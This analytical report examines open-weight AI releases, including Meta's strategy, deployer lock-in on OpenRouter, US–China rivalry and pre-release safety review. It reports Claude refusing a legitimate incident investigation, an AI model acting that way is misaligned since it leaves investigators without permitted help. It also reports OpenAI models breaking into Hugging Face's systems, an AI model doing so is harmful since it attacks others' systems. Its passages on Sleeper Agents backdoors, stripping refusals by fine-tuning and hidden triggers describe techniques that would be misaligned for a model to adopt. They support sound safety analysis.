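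That weakness may help explain the return to open weights. A developer whose model is not the best can compete on price, and Zuckerberg wrote in July that Meta was focused on strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). Giving away the weights lowers the price further and puts pressure on rivals that charge more. Chinese developers had already won American customers with inexpensive open models. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) linked the August release to Zuckerberg's call for lower barriers so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones.

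Safety could also explain some of the pattern. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was publishing the weights, and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. But keeping the newest model closed and publishing a weaker one is also a good way to make money, since customers who want the best model have to pay for it. The releases alone can't show which reason mattered more.

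Llama does not fit any of the strategies in Xu and colleagues' model. Meta gave it away without relying on fees from deployers, so it had to benefit in other ways, such as from outside improvements or weaker rivals. The April version of Muse Spark isn't a clear case of Defend either, because Meta was hardly selling access to it. A variant of Xu and colleagues' model, in which one company owns both the AI model and the product, seems closer. In that variant, the company chooses full openness because this lowers its own adaptation costs and its product can't switch to a rival's model. Meta instead kept Muse Spark's weights private, perhaps because its engineers could study them without publishing them.

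By October, Meta's approach looked more like the Dominate strategy, with low prices and considerable but incomplete openness. The licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use the model for free but sets some commercial terms. However, Xu and colleagues warn that prices and usage figures aren't enough to identify a strategy, since marketing or a difference in quality could produce the same pattern. Meta would also have to keep deployers on services it earns money from, even though seven other companies offered the same model from the first day.

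### Reasons other than profit

Scientists have long published their methods and materials so that others can check and extend their work. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, follows this norm by releasing the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Meta's open releases are more limited, as Griffin and Wagner note about Muse Glimmer, so outsiders can't repeat the training to find out why the model behaves as it does.

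Wider access is another motive. The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public institutions use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Zuckerberg also makes a political argument. In an essay published with Muse Glimmer, he warned against leaving control of superintelligence to a few people, companies or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) interpreted the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

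Both readings can be right, because widening access mostly serves Meta's commercial interests too. The two aims conflict in the case of Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg has suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret, yet Meta has kept its own closed. Security may be a good reason to withhold the weights, but it hardly explains why Meta has published no performance results for the model.

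## Do freely downloadable models tie deployers to one ecosystem?

A free model can attract many deployers without tying any of them to it. The best evidence of lock-in would be deployers who stay after a better or cheaper model appears, together with measurements showing that switching takes a lot of money or work. Popularity alone does not show lock-in, since the model may still be the best choice for the deployers who use it.

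Most published statistics measure how much people use a model. Only a few studies follow deployers over time, and nearly all rely on data from the OpenRouter marketplace.

### What the popularity figures count

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's count of nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024. Many downloads are repeats, because software often fetches a model automatically. A company with 50 servers that each fetch the model once a day generates about 1,500 downloads a month for a single product, but a hosting company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face (2026) compares regions by all-time downloads, a total that can only rise, so it can't show that anyone has left an ecosystem.

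Published adaptations, such as the more than 150,000 based on Alibaba's Qwen models, are better evidence of commitment because each one took some work. But a programmer can publish an adaptation and never use it again. Xu and colleagues point out that the Qwen figure counts models on Hugging Face and does not measure market share.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter. Tokens are the fragments of words in which developers measure and price text. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama models 4.0 trillion. DeepSeek overtook Llama there despite Llama's enormous number of downloads. However, OpenRouter's data exclude models that firms run on their own machines, which are most often small models.

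Token counts also give more weight to long tasks. By June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, but open models did not lead in the number of requests, according to Business Standard (2026).

Investors' reactions are a much more indirect measure, since they don't reveal whether a deployer that tries a free model will keep it. Björkegren examined 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, and compared bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, though in some tests the rise was not clearly distinguishable from the general trend. Investors may expect the two kinds of release to affect the economy differently, or other news may have come out at the same time.

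### A third of usage and 4 percent of revenue

In July 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4 percent of the revenue. These figures appear to come from two different studies.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, confirms that Mozilla used their 100-trillion-token dataset. Mozilla's figure of 4 percent of revenue matches an earlier study of the same marketplace, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which found that open models averaged 20.67 percent of tokens and 4.18 percent of revenue from May to September 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's report but pairs the 4 percent with 20 percent of usage,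 as Nagle and Yue do.

Low prices explain most of the difference between usage and revenue. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66 percent as much as closed ones on average, weighted by usage. Suppose that closed models charge $1 for a unit of text and open models charge $0.157. If deployers buy 100 units in the observed proportions, they spend:

- 20.67 × $0.157 = $3.24 on open models
- 79.33 × $1 = $79.33 on closed models

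Open models then receive 3.9 percent of the money, close to the measured 4.18 percent. If they had a third of the usage at the same relative price, they would receive about 7 percent. The popular version therefore makes the gap look wider than it was in either period.

Open models are cheap partly because hosting companies compete to run them. When Nagle and Yue wrote, 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. People also used open and closed models for different tasks. Role-play, such as interactive stories and character chat, made up more than half of the text that open models processed. In programming, Anthropic's closed models received more than 60 percent of spending for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied.

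These revenue figures count what customers pay for access, and much of the money for open models goes to outside hosts. A firm that runs a free model on its own machines adds nothing to either figure. A small share of revenue is therefore weak evidence of whether publishing weights helps a developer that wants to sell chips or weaken a rival.

The usage figure is also out of date. Tunguz, an investor, calculated that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of OpenRouter tokens in June 2026, counting only tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. At the 2025 price ratio, that share would bring in about a quarter of the revenue, so combining it with the old 4 percent revenue share would be misleading.

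### What deployers do when a better model appears

Nagle and Yue come closest to testing for lock-in directly. They found that deployers kept buying closed models that cost more than an open alternative and scored worse on standard tests. Switching to the better open models would have saved customers an estimated $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of what they spent there.

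Switching costs could explain this, but so could trust in a brand, reluctance to use foreign models, or qualities the tests do not measure. Nagle and Yue could not separate these causes. If switching costs are the reason, they tie deployers to closed models, the opposite of what a developer hopes to achieve by giving its weights away.

Leadership among open models has changed quickly. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models processed more than half of all open-model tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, no open model had more than about 25%. Models from the Chinese developer MiniMax went from no traffic to a substantial amount within one quarter, which Aubakirova and colleagues interpret as a sign of "low switching friction".

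They also found that some early users of a model stay with it far longer than later users do, which they attribute to a good fit between the model and those early users' needs. Fit alone is not lock-in, because those users might leave for a model that suited them better. Employees of OpenRouter and of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter, wrote the study, and OpenRouter's business depends on deployers who want to switch.

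Zhang and colleagues followed 277 applications on OpenRouter between April 2025 and November 2026. A frontier version's share of an application's tokens fell by about 5 percent a week, which would halve it in roughly 12 weeks. New frontier versions typically joined an application's ten most-used models a week after reaching the marketplace, but deployers moved their work gradually. Across the marketplace, half of the eventual shift to a new set of models took about five and a half weeks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to deployers having to test a new version and adapt the product to it.

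Deployers who replace models often could still be loyal to a developer if they mostly switch to its newer versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate this loyalty on a scale where 0 means a new version takes customers from its developer's older versions and from rivals in proportion to their market shares, and values near 1 mean it takes them almost entirely from its developer's older versions. Their estimate is 0.21 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.39), which suggests that deployers on OpenRouter have some attachment to developers, but not much.

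Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. The lead changed eleven times, but other developers held it for only ten weeks in total, and for less than two weeks at a time on average. Anthropic's lead may reflect customer loyalty, but it also kept releasing better models and produced 8 of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market in this period. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of the revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic also keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so free downloads cannot explain the longest lead in the data.

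Studies conflict on how many deployers use more than one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications commonly use several models at once. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and that the median application sent all of its tokens to one model. Both findings can be true if "commonly" means about a third of applications. An application that uses one model at a time may still replace it every few months, so using a single model does not prove lock-in.

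All these results probably understate lock-in elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for access to language models.

### Changing a setting and moving a product

The argument that switching models is very easy starts with how deployers connect to them. A routing service such as OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and passes them to whichever model the deployer names. Deployers also write most of their instructions in ordinary language, which any model can process. If the new model gives worse answers, a deployer can switch back the same day.

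A replacement model may accept the same instructions but follow them differently, for example by writing longer answers or using a tool at the wrong moment. A deployer has to find these differences with its own tests, then adjust the instructions until the product works again. If it trained an adapted version of the old model, it can reuse the training data but has to pay for the training again. Some of its experience with the old model also becomes less useful. For a coding assistant, as Xu and colleagues note, that includes tests tuned with records of which suggestions programmers accepted.

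Survey results suggest that trying an open model is much easier than relying on one. Mozilla found that 79 percent of developers use open models, but only 51 percent have deployed them in production (products or systems that people depend on), compared with 63 percent for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributes the gap to a lack of mature tools and support. The sample size is unclear because Mozilla reports more than 950 developers and Carey reports 1,494. The survey did not measure what switching would cost.

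Price changes can reveal hidden switching costs too. If switching were free, a developer that raised its price would lose customers almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues report that two heavily used models started with promotional prices and became much more expensive once deployers had adopted them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly tripled in price in July 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly quadrupled in price in August 2026. This fits the pattern of low introductory prices that Farrell and Klemperer describe, though Zhang and colleagues do not say how many customers the two models lost.

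They do estimate how customers responded to 23 price changes of at least 10 percent for closed models. After one week, the effect on usage was close to zero. After twelve weeks, each 1 percent change in price had moved a model's share by about 0.9 percent in the opposite direction. The estimate is rough because some shares were already moving before the price changed, but it suggests that deployers take weeks or months to respond to prices.

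### A chatbot and a coding agent

A deployer also has to compare the cost of moving with what it would gain. Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns, and a software company sells a coding agent that edits and runs customers' programs. Both could move to an equally good model that costs 40 percent less. The figures in this example are invented.

| Cost of moving | Chatbot | Coding agent |
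|---|---|---|
| Changing the connection | $100 | $5,000 |
| Rewriting instructions | $900 | $30,000 |
| Testing the new model | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Retraining an adapted version | $0 | $40,000 |
| Adjusting tools and stored memory | $0 | $80,000 |
| Contract, security check and staff training | $1,000 | $35,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,000** | **$250,000** |
| Current model bill per month | $500 | $200,000 |
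| Saving per month | $200 | $80,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 20 months | About 3 months |

The coding agent costs more than 60 times as much to move, but the company recovers the money far sooner because it uses the model so heavily. Although the shop has a simple product, it would lose money by switching if it expected to replace the chatbot within a year and a half.

The shop could skip the tests and just change the connection, which would pay for itself in two weeks. That may be reasonable if the worst likely mistake is a wrong delivery date. The software company can't skip its tests, since a faulty agent could delete a customer's work. But it can make its next move cheaper by building tests and tools that work with any model. That move might cost $110,000 and pay for itself in about six weeks.

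Most of these costs would be the same whether or not the old model was free to download. Open weights mainly help a deployer that wants to keep its old model.

The OpenRouter data fit this reasoning. A frontier version's share of tokens halved in about 9 weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, but did not fall during the first year in translation. In 2026, versions more than a year old still did 12 percent of translation work, but only 0.2 percent of programming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large customers recover the cost of switching within weeks, while small ones may never recover it.

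A second explanation is that a small improvement in capability matters more in programming than in tasks such as translation. A translation service may keep an old model because it already translates well enough, so slow replacement does not always mean lock-in.

### Where lock-in lies

A deployer depends on several layers besides the model, and each has its own switching costs:

| Layer | What a deployer would have to replace | Likely strength of lock-in |
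|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model and any versions adapted from it | Weak for most deployers, stronger for those with expensive adaptations |
| Cloud or host | Contracts, security approvals, data stored with the company | Weak for open models with many hosts, probably stronger for large companies |
| Tools | Instructions, tests, memory and agent software | Potentially strong, but nobody has measured it well |
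| Product | Users' habits, saved conversations and connected accounts | Potentially strong, with little direct evidence |

Open weights give deployers the most freedom in their choice of host, because they can change hosts and keep the same model. Changing hosts still takes some effort. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offering the same open model differ widely in performance. In its sample, 77.1 percent of default routing settings put performance, such as speed, ahead of the lowest price.

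Some developers also charge much more than outside hosts for their own open models. Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open-weight models, each sold by its developer and at least two other hosts. The developer's price was typically about 3.7 times the cheapest host's. Alibaba charged almost six times as much as the cheapest host, while DeepSeek charged only about 10 percent more. Some deployers may pay extra for speed or reliability, and contracts may tie others to a developer's cloud. List prices alone don't show how many deployers pay the higher price.

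Tools may matter more as deployers build agents. The software around an agent, often called a harness, controls what the model can see, remember and do. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that leading developers are making this layer hard to leave. He advises deployers to store an agent's memory in a format that other systems can read and to keep a second model ready. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, so he has a reason to stress the danger of closed tools. His argument is still plausible, because an agent that has stored months of a customer's instructions and files is harder to replace than the model it calls. But the fast turnover among coding agents on OpenRouter suggests that many harnesses can already work with new models.

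Customers can stay with a product even when the model behind it changes completely. Zhang and colleagues note that developers' own consumer apps usually switch users automatically to a new default model when it comes out. Someone who has used the same chat app for three years may have used a dozen models without choosing any of them. For a developer that publishes its weights, this loyalty is more useful than downloads, but it has to come from an app, a hosting service or a set of tools that rivals cannot copy along with the model.

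## How does competition between the United States and China affect releases?

A model family popular abroad can bring its home country business and influence, so governments have begun to care which models deployers choose. China is especially strong in open-weight models. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. American companies now cite this rivalry as a reason to publish weights, and opponents of a slowdown use it to argue against holding models back.

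### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download it, and its licence allowed almost any use, including commercial use. A week later, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history.

R1 takes relatively little computing power to run because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, suits developers who are short of chips, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek also published smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had trained using R1.

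In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed would protect its developer only for a while. He said that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people, and that he considered it more a cultural choice than a commercial one.

Outsiders have suggested several other motives. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, discusses most of them, but the evidence is uneven:

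| Possible reason | Evidence | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and recruitment | Liang gave this reason | Stated |
| Too few chips to serve customers | Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3 | Inferred |
| Foreign customers' distrust of Chinese APIs | A customer can run the weights without sending data to China | Inferred |
| Cloud sales | Alibaba sells cloud services built around Qwen | The business is documented, its weight in the decision is inferred |
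| State policy | National plans have promoted open source since 2017 | The policy is documented, its effect on particular releases is inferred |
| Pressure on expensive American rivals | Chinese models are much cheaper | Inferred |

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motive for releasing a model's weights from the benefits of the release. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It released the weights on July 27, which let companies with spare servers offer K3 to the people Moonshot could not serve. But Moonshot had already called K3 an open-weight model at launch, so the shortage did not cause the decision, though the company may have anticipated the shortage.

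The government's role is also easy to overstate. DeepSeek seems to have received little or no direct state support before its breakthrough. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after the company's previous model, V3, had attracted wide attention. At least 72 local government agencies had adopted DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Officials mostly embraced a success they had not planned, although the state had helped create the conditions for it by funding research and training engineers.

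Competition within China also affected releases. The head of Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models. After permissively licensed models from DeepSeek and others succeeded, Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

### Signs that China may close some models

Chinese developers have begun to ask for more in return for their weights. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to credit the model. For K3, such users need a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (TechNode, August 2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue large companies earn from its next open-weight model.

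On November 16, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights private. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Its approach resembles that of Meta, which publishes some strong models and charges for the best one.

In early July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On July 17, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech that also stressed security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

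On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers large models that meet any of several tests, which Stan (2026) lists in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*:

- training took more than 10^26 calculations
- the model has more than 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) and Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion) both exceed the second limit. Separate restrictions apply to models of any size trained on sensitive Chinese data, and the draft would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive "core data".

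These controls would still allow open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already in the public domain and offer simplified licensing for new open-source releases. They also don't cover access through an API or app. Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since October 16. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so and could license their models abroad. The public consultation ended on November 15, and the ministry does not appear to have issued final rules since.

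Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the next day. The model is closed and offered through an API, so it avoids the proposed controls. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep it closed, and there is no public evidence that officials asked it to. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now.

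Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the Chinese government's position, because China already monitors online life closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. British and American government testers rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in this area, so the danger may not yet have seemed large enough. The commerce ministry has since named AI that writes and alters malicious software as one reason for the new controls.

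### The American response

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as valuable for innovation, research and worldwide adoption. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* treats both as signs of a shift towards openness as a national strategy.

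But OpenAI had already announced in March that it would release an open-weight model, so the plan did not prompt that decision. DeepSeek is a more likely influence. Eleven days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave practical reasons, such as serving customers who want to run models on their own machines. It also gave a national reason, that American open models would help to extend "democratic AI rails".

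By July 2026, some officials and commentators wanted to restrict open weights, and supporters of open weights organised to stop them. Nvidia's letter of July 24 appeared a week after the launch of Kimi K3 and three days before Moonshot released the model's weights. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would drive innovation overseas. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that lawmakers should distinguish from theft. The signatories never mention China, but the letter's title and closing appeal are about American leadership.

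The list of signatories has grown from 25 organisations to more than 200, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic declined to sign, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026), an article on the renewed dispute over open and closed models. Like Nvidia, many signatories would profit from freely available model weights whether or not they strengthened the United States.

Several companies now use nationality to sell open models. Reflection AI, a start-up that raised $2 billion in 2025 with backing from Nvidia, calls itself America's open frontier laboratory. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. Amazon presented Ergo, whose weights it released on December 1, 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the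 tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. For a customer that refuses to use Chinese models, an American one can be worth choosing even if it is weaker.

These national arguments better explain why a company publishes weights than when. OpenAI took more than four months to release gpt-oss after announcing its plan, and none of these companies has publicly said that it shortened a safety review because of China. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not seem to have justified R1 or K3 mainly in national terms, even if Beijing has made use of their success.

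European deployers have reason to worry about both countries. In June 2026, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and four months later China proposed its export controls. A company that already has a model's weights can keep using it through such disputes. Mistral has long offered its models to European firms and governments as a way to depend less on American suppliers. In late October, it released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). This independence is limited because Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips. Mistral also signed the letter on American AI leadership, presumably because restrictions on open weights would threaten its business too.

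### Should the United States ban Chinese open-weight models?

Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley about whether the US should ban Chinese open source models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*). The strongest security argument for a ban is that a model could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible, using models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A government could order a developer to build in such a trigger, and a tester who did not know the trigger might never find it. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done this, but supporters of a ban can reply that a well-hidden trigger would leave no evidence until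 someone used it.

Another concern is that firms could come to depend on Chinese models. The Chinese government could block the next version of a model, leaving firms that use it with an ageing copy and no further fixes from its developer. Cheap Chinese models may also reduce the income that American developers need to fund research.

Opponents reply that a ban would be costly and hard to enforce. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese carmakers expanded elsewhere. China might also retaliate. A ban could not remove existing copies, and regulators would have to decide how to treat American products that contain adapted Chinese models.

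A Chinese model has also helped to defend an American company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked Claude models to help analyse the attack. Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and carrying one out. The investigators then used a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. An equally good American open-weight model might have done the same, so the episode is stronger evidence for the value of open weights than for the value of Chinese models in particular.

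A restriction limited to sensitive uses seems easier to defend than a general ban. In a power grid or a weapons system, a single triggered action could do enormous damage, and the owner can pay for another model. A student who uses Qwen to summarise articles poses little such risk. If the worry is that personal data will reach China, a rule on Chinese-hosted apps and APIs would address it more directly.

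A separate proposal would stop American developers from publishing the weights of their most advanced models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that this would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. The argument is strong as long as Chinese developers keep publishing comparable models. If Beijing stopped them from publishing the best ones, withholding American weights would push fewer users towards Chinese models, and an American release could become the main way for others to obtain such capabilities.

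### How large is the American lead?

Dario Amodei has put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar estimate of less than a year, but it compares closed models with open ones, so it could miss a Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

Chinese developers sometimes suggest a smaller gap. Moonshot described K3 as approaching Anthropic's Fable in performance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed Qwen4-Max was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in coding. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2 by then. The gap also varies by skill, since the British and American testers found Chinese models well behind in cyberattacks.

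The difference in computing power looks much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers only two sites, but Epoch also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. DeepSeek has started to work around the shortage. According to TechNode, it said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

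Efficient designs like R1's help explain how developers with fewer chips can stay within months of the leaders. Distillation from American models may also be part of the reason. American companies still have more computing power, so they can serve more customers and run more AI agents on research, which could widen the gap as AI does more of that research.

### What a delay would use up

Suppose that a delay stopped all American progress while Chinese developers continued at full speed. It would then use up the following share of the lead:

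| Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 1% |
| 14 days | 8% | 4% |
| 28 days (20 working days) | 15% | 8% |
| 42 days | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days | 49% | 25% |

A safety review before public release would use up much less of the American lead, because the developer can keep improving its models and using them internally while outsiders test. The delays also would not add up from one release to the next. If every American model came out 28 days later than it otherwise would, the public would remain 28 days behind, however many models were released.

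Delays in development have more varied effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

Making developers wait before they use a new model to help build its successors slows development more, because each model speeds up work on the next. With a 14-day wait after every improvement, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month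 lead, but less than half of a 12-month one. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, which assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

### A lead in capability and a lead in adoption

People who warn that slower releases would give China the lead do not always say whether they mean capability or adoption. A country leads in capability if its developers have the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and in adoption if more people and companies build on its models. The United States is ahead in capability, while China is ahead in downloads of open models. According to Just Security, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year.

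Holding back a finished model for a few weeks barely affects the US lead in capability. The American developer loses some income and user feedback, but Chinese rivals also have to wait longer before they can study or distil the model. Publishing the weights can shorten the lead, because Chinese developers can download them too.

Adoption depends more directly on which models deployers can get, and when. A government or large company may choose a model only once every few years, so a model released a month late could miss an important decision. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. Most deployers can reconsider more often, and on OpenRouter they usually switch within weeks when a better model appears.

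Many users of Chinese open models want weights they can download or prices well below those of frontier models. Releasing a closed, expensive American model three weeks earlier would do little to win them over. These users care far more about whether American developers publish good, cheap models at all.

Moonshot launched K3 a month after the American withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, and soon had more demand than it could handle. Some of that demand may have come from customers who had lost access to Anthropic's models. But K3 was also new, strong and inexpensive, so the timing alone cannot show how many customers Anthropic lost because of the withdrawal.

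### A slowdown longer than the lead

The leading proposals for slowing AI development differ over how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive supports a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. If safety research needs only a few extra months, American developers could take that time and still be ahead of their Chinese competitors.

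Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

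Arithmetic supports Lifland's point about the lead. If the United States stopped for three years with a one-year lead, China would overtake it unless Chinese progress slowed to less than a third of its previous speed. Progress would probably slow somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models, but they also do original research, so a slowdown that large seems doubtful. The argument holds only if safety work takes years, which Amodei does not accept.

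Rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement necessary, but could also undermine it. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, and Xi has called for better protection against loss of control over AI. Neither side has agreed to slow down. The chip controls that Amodei wants to keep would give the United States more time if talks failed. However, Beijing presents them as an attempt to hold China back, which may make it less willing to accept limits on its own models.

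## What must a safety review check before weights are published?

Extra review time is most valuable for a model whose weights will be public, because the developer can't recall or correct existing copies. The published files also don't include the filters that a host places around a model.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still hinders casual misuse, but a skilled person can undo it with further training. The developer also can't see what people ask their copies to do, so it may never learn that it underestimated the danger.

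When an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing some dangerous biology requests, OpenAI's external filters were still a second barrier. A downloadable model would have had only its refusals to protect against misuse, and users could remove those.

A safety review before publication has to estimate what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals, trained it further and connected it to better tools. It also has to allow a margin for future tools, because people will still be able to run today's copies with them.

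### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would alter that version before making such requests.

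OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, at least $1 million worth of computing power and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The biology version also learned to make better use of a web browser. OpenAI kept these versions private. The study left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level of that ability.

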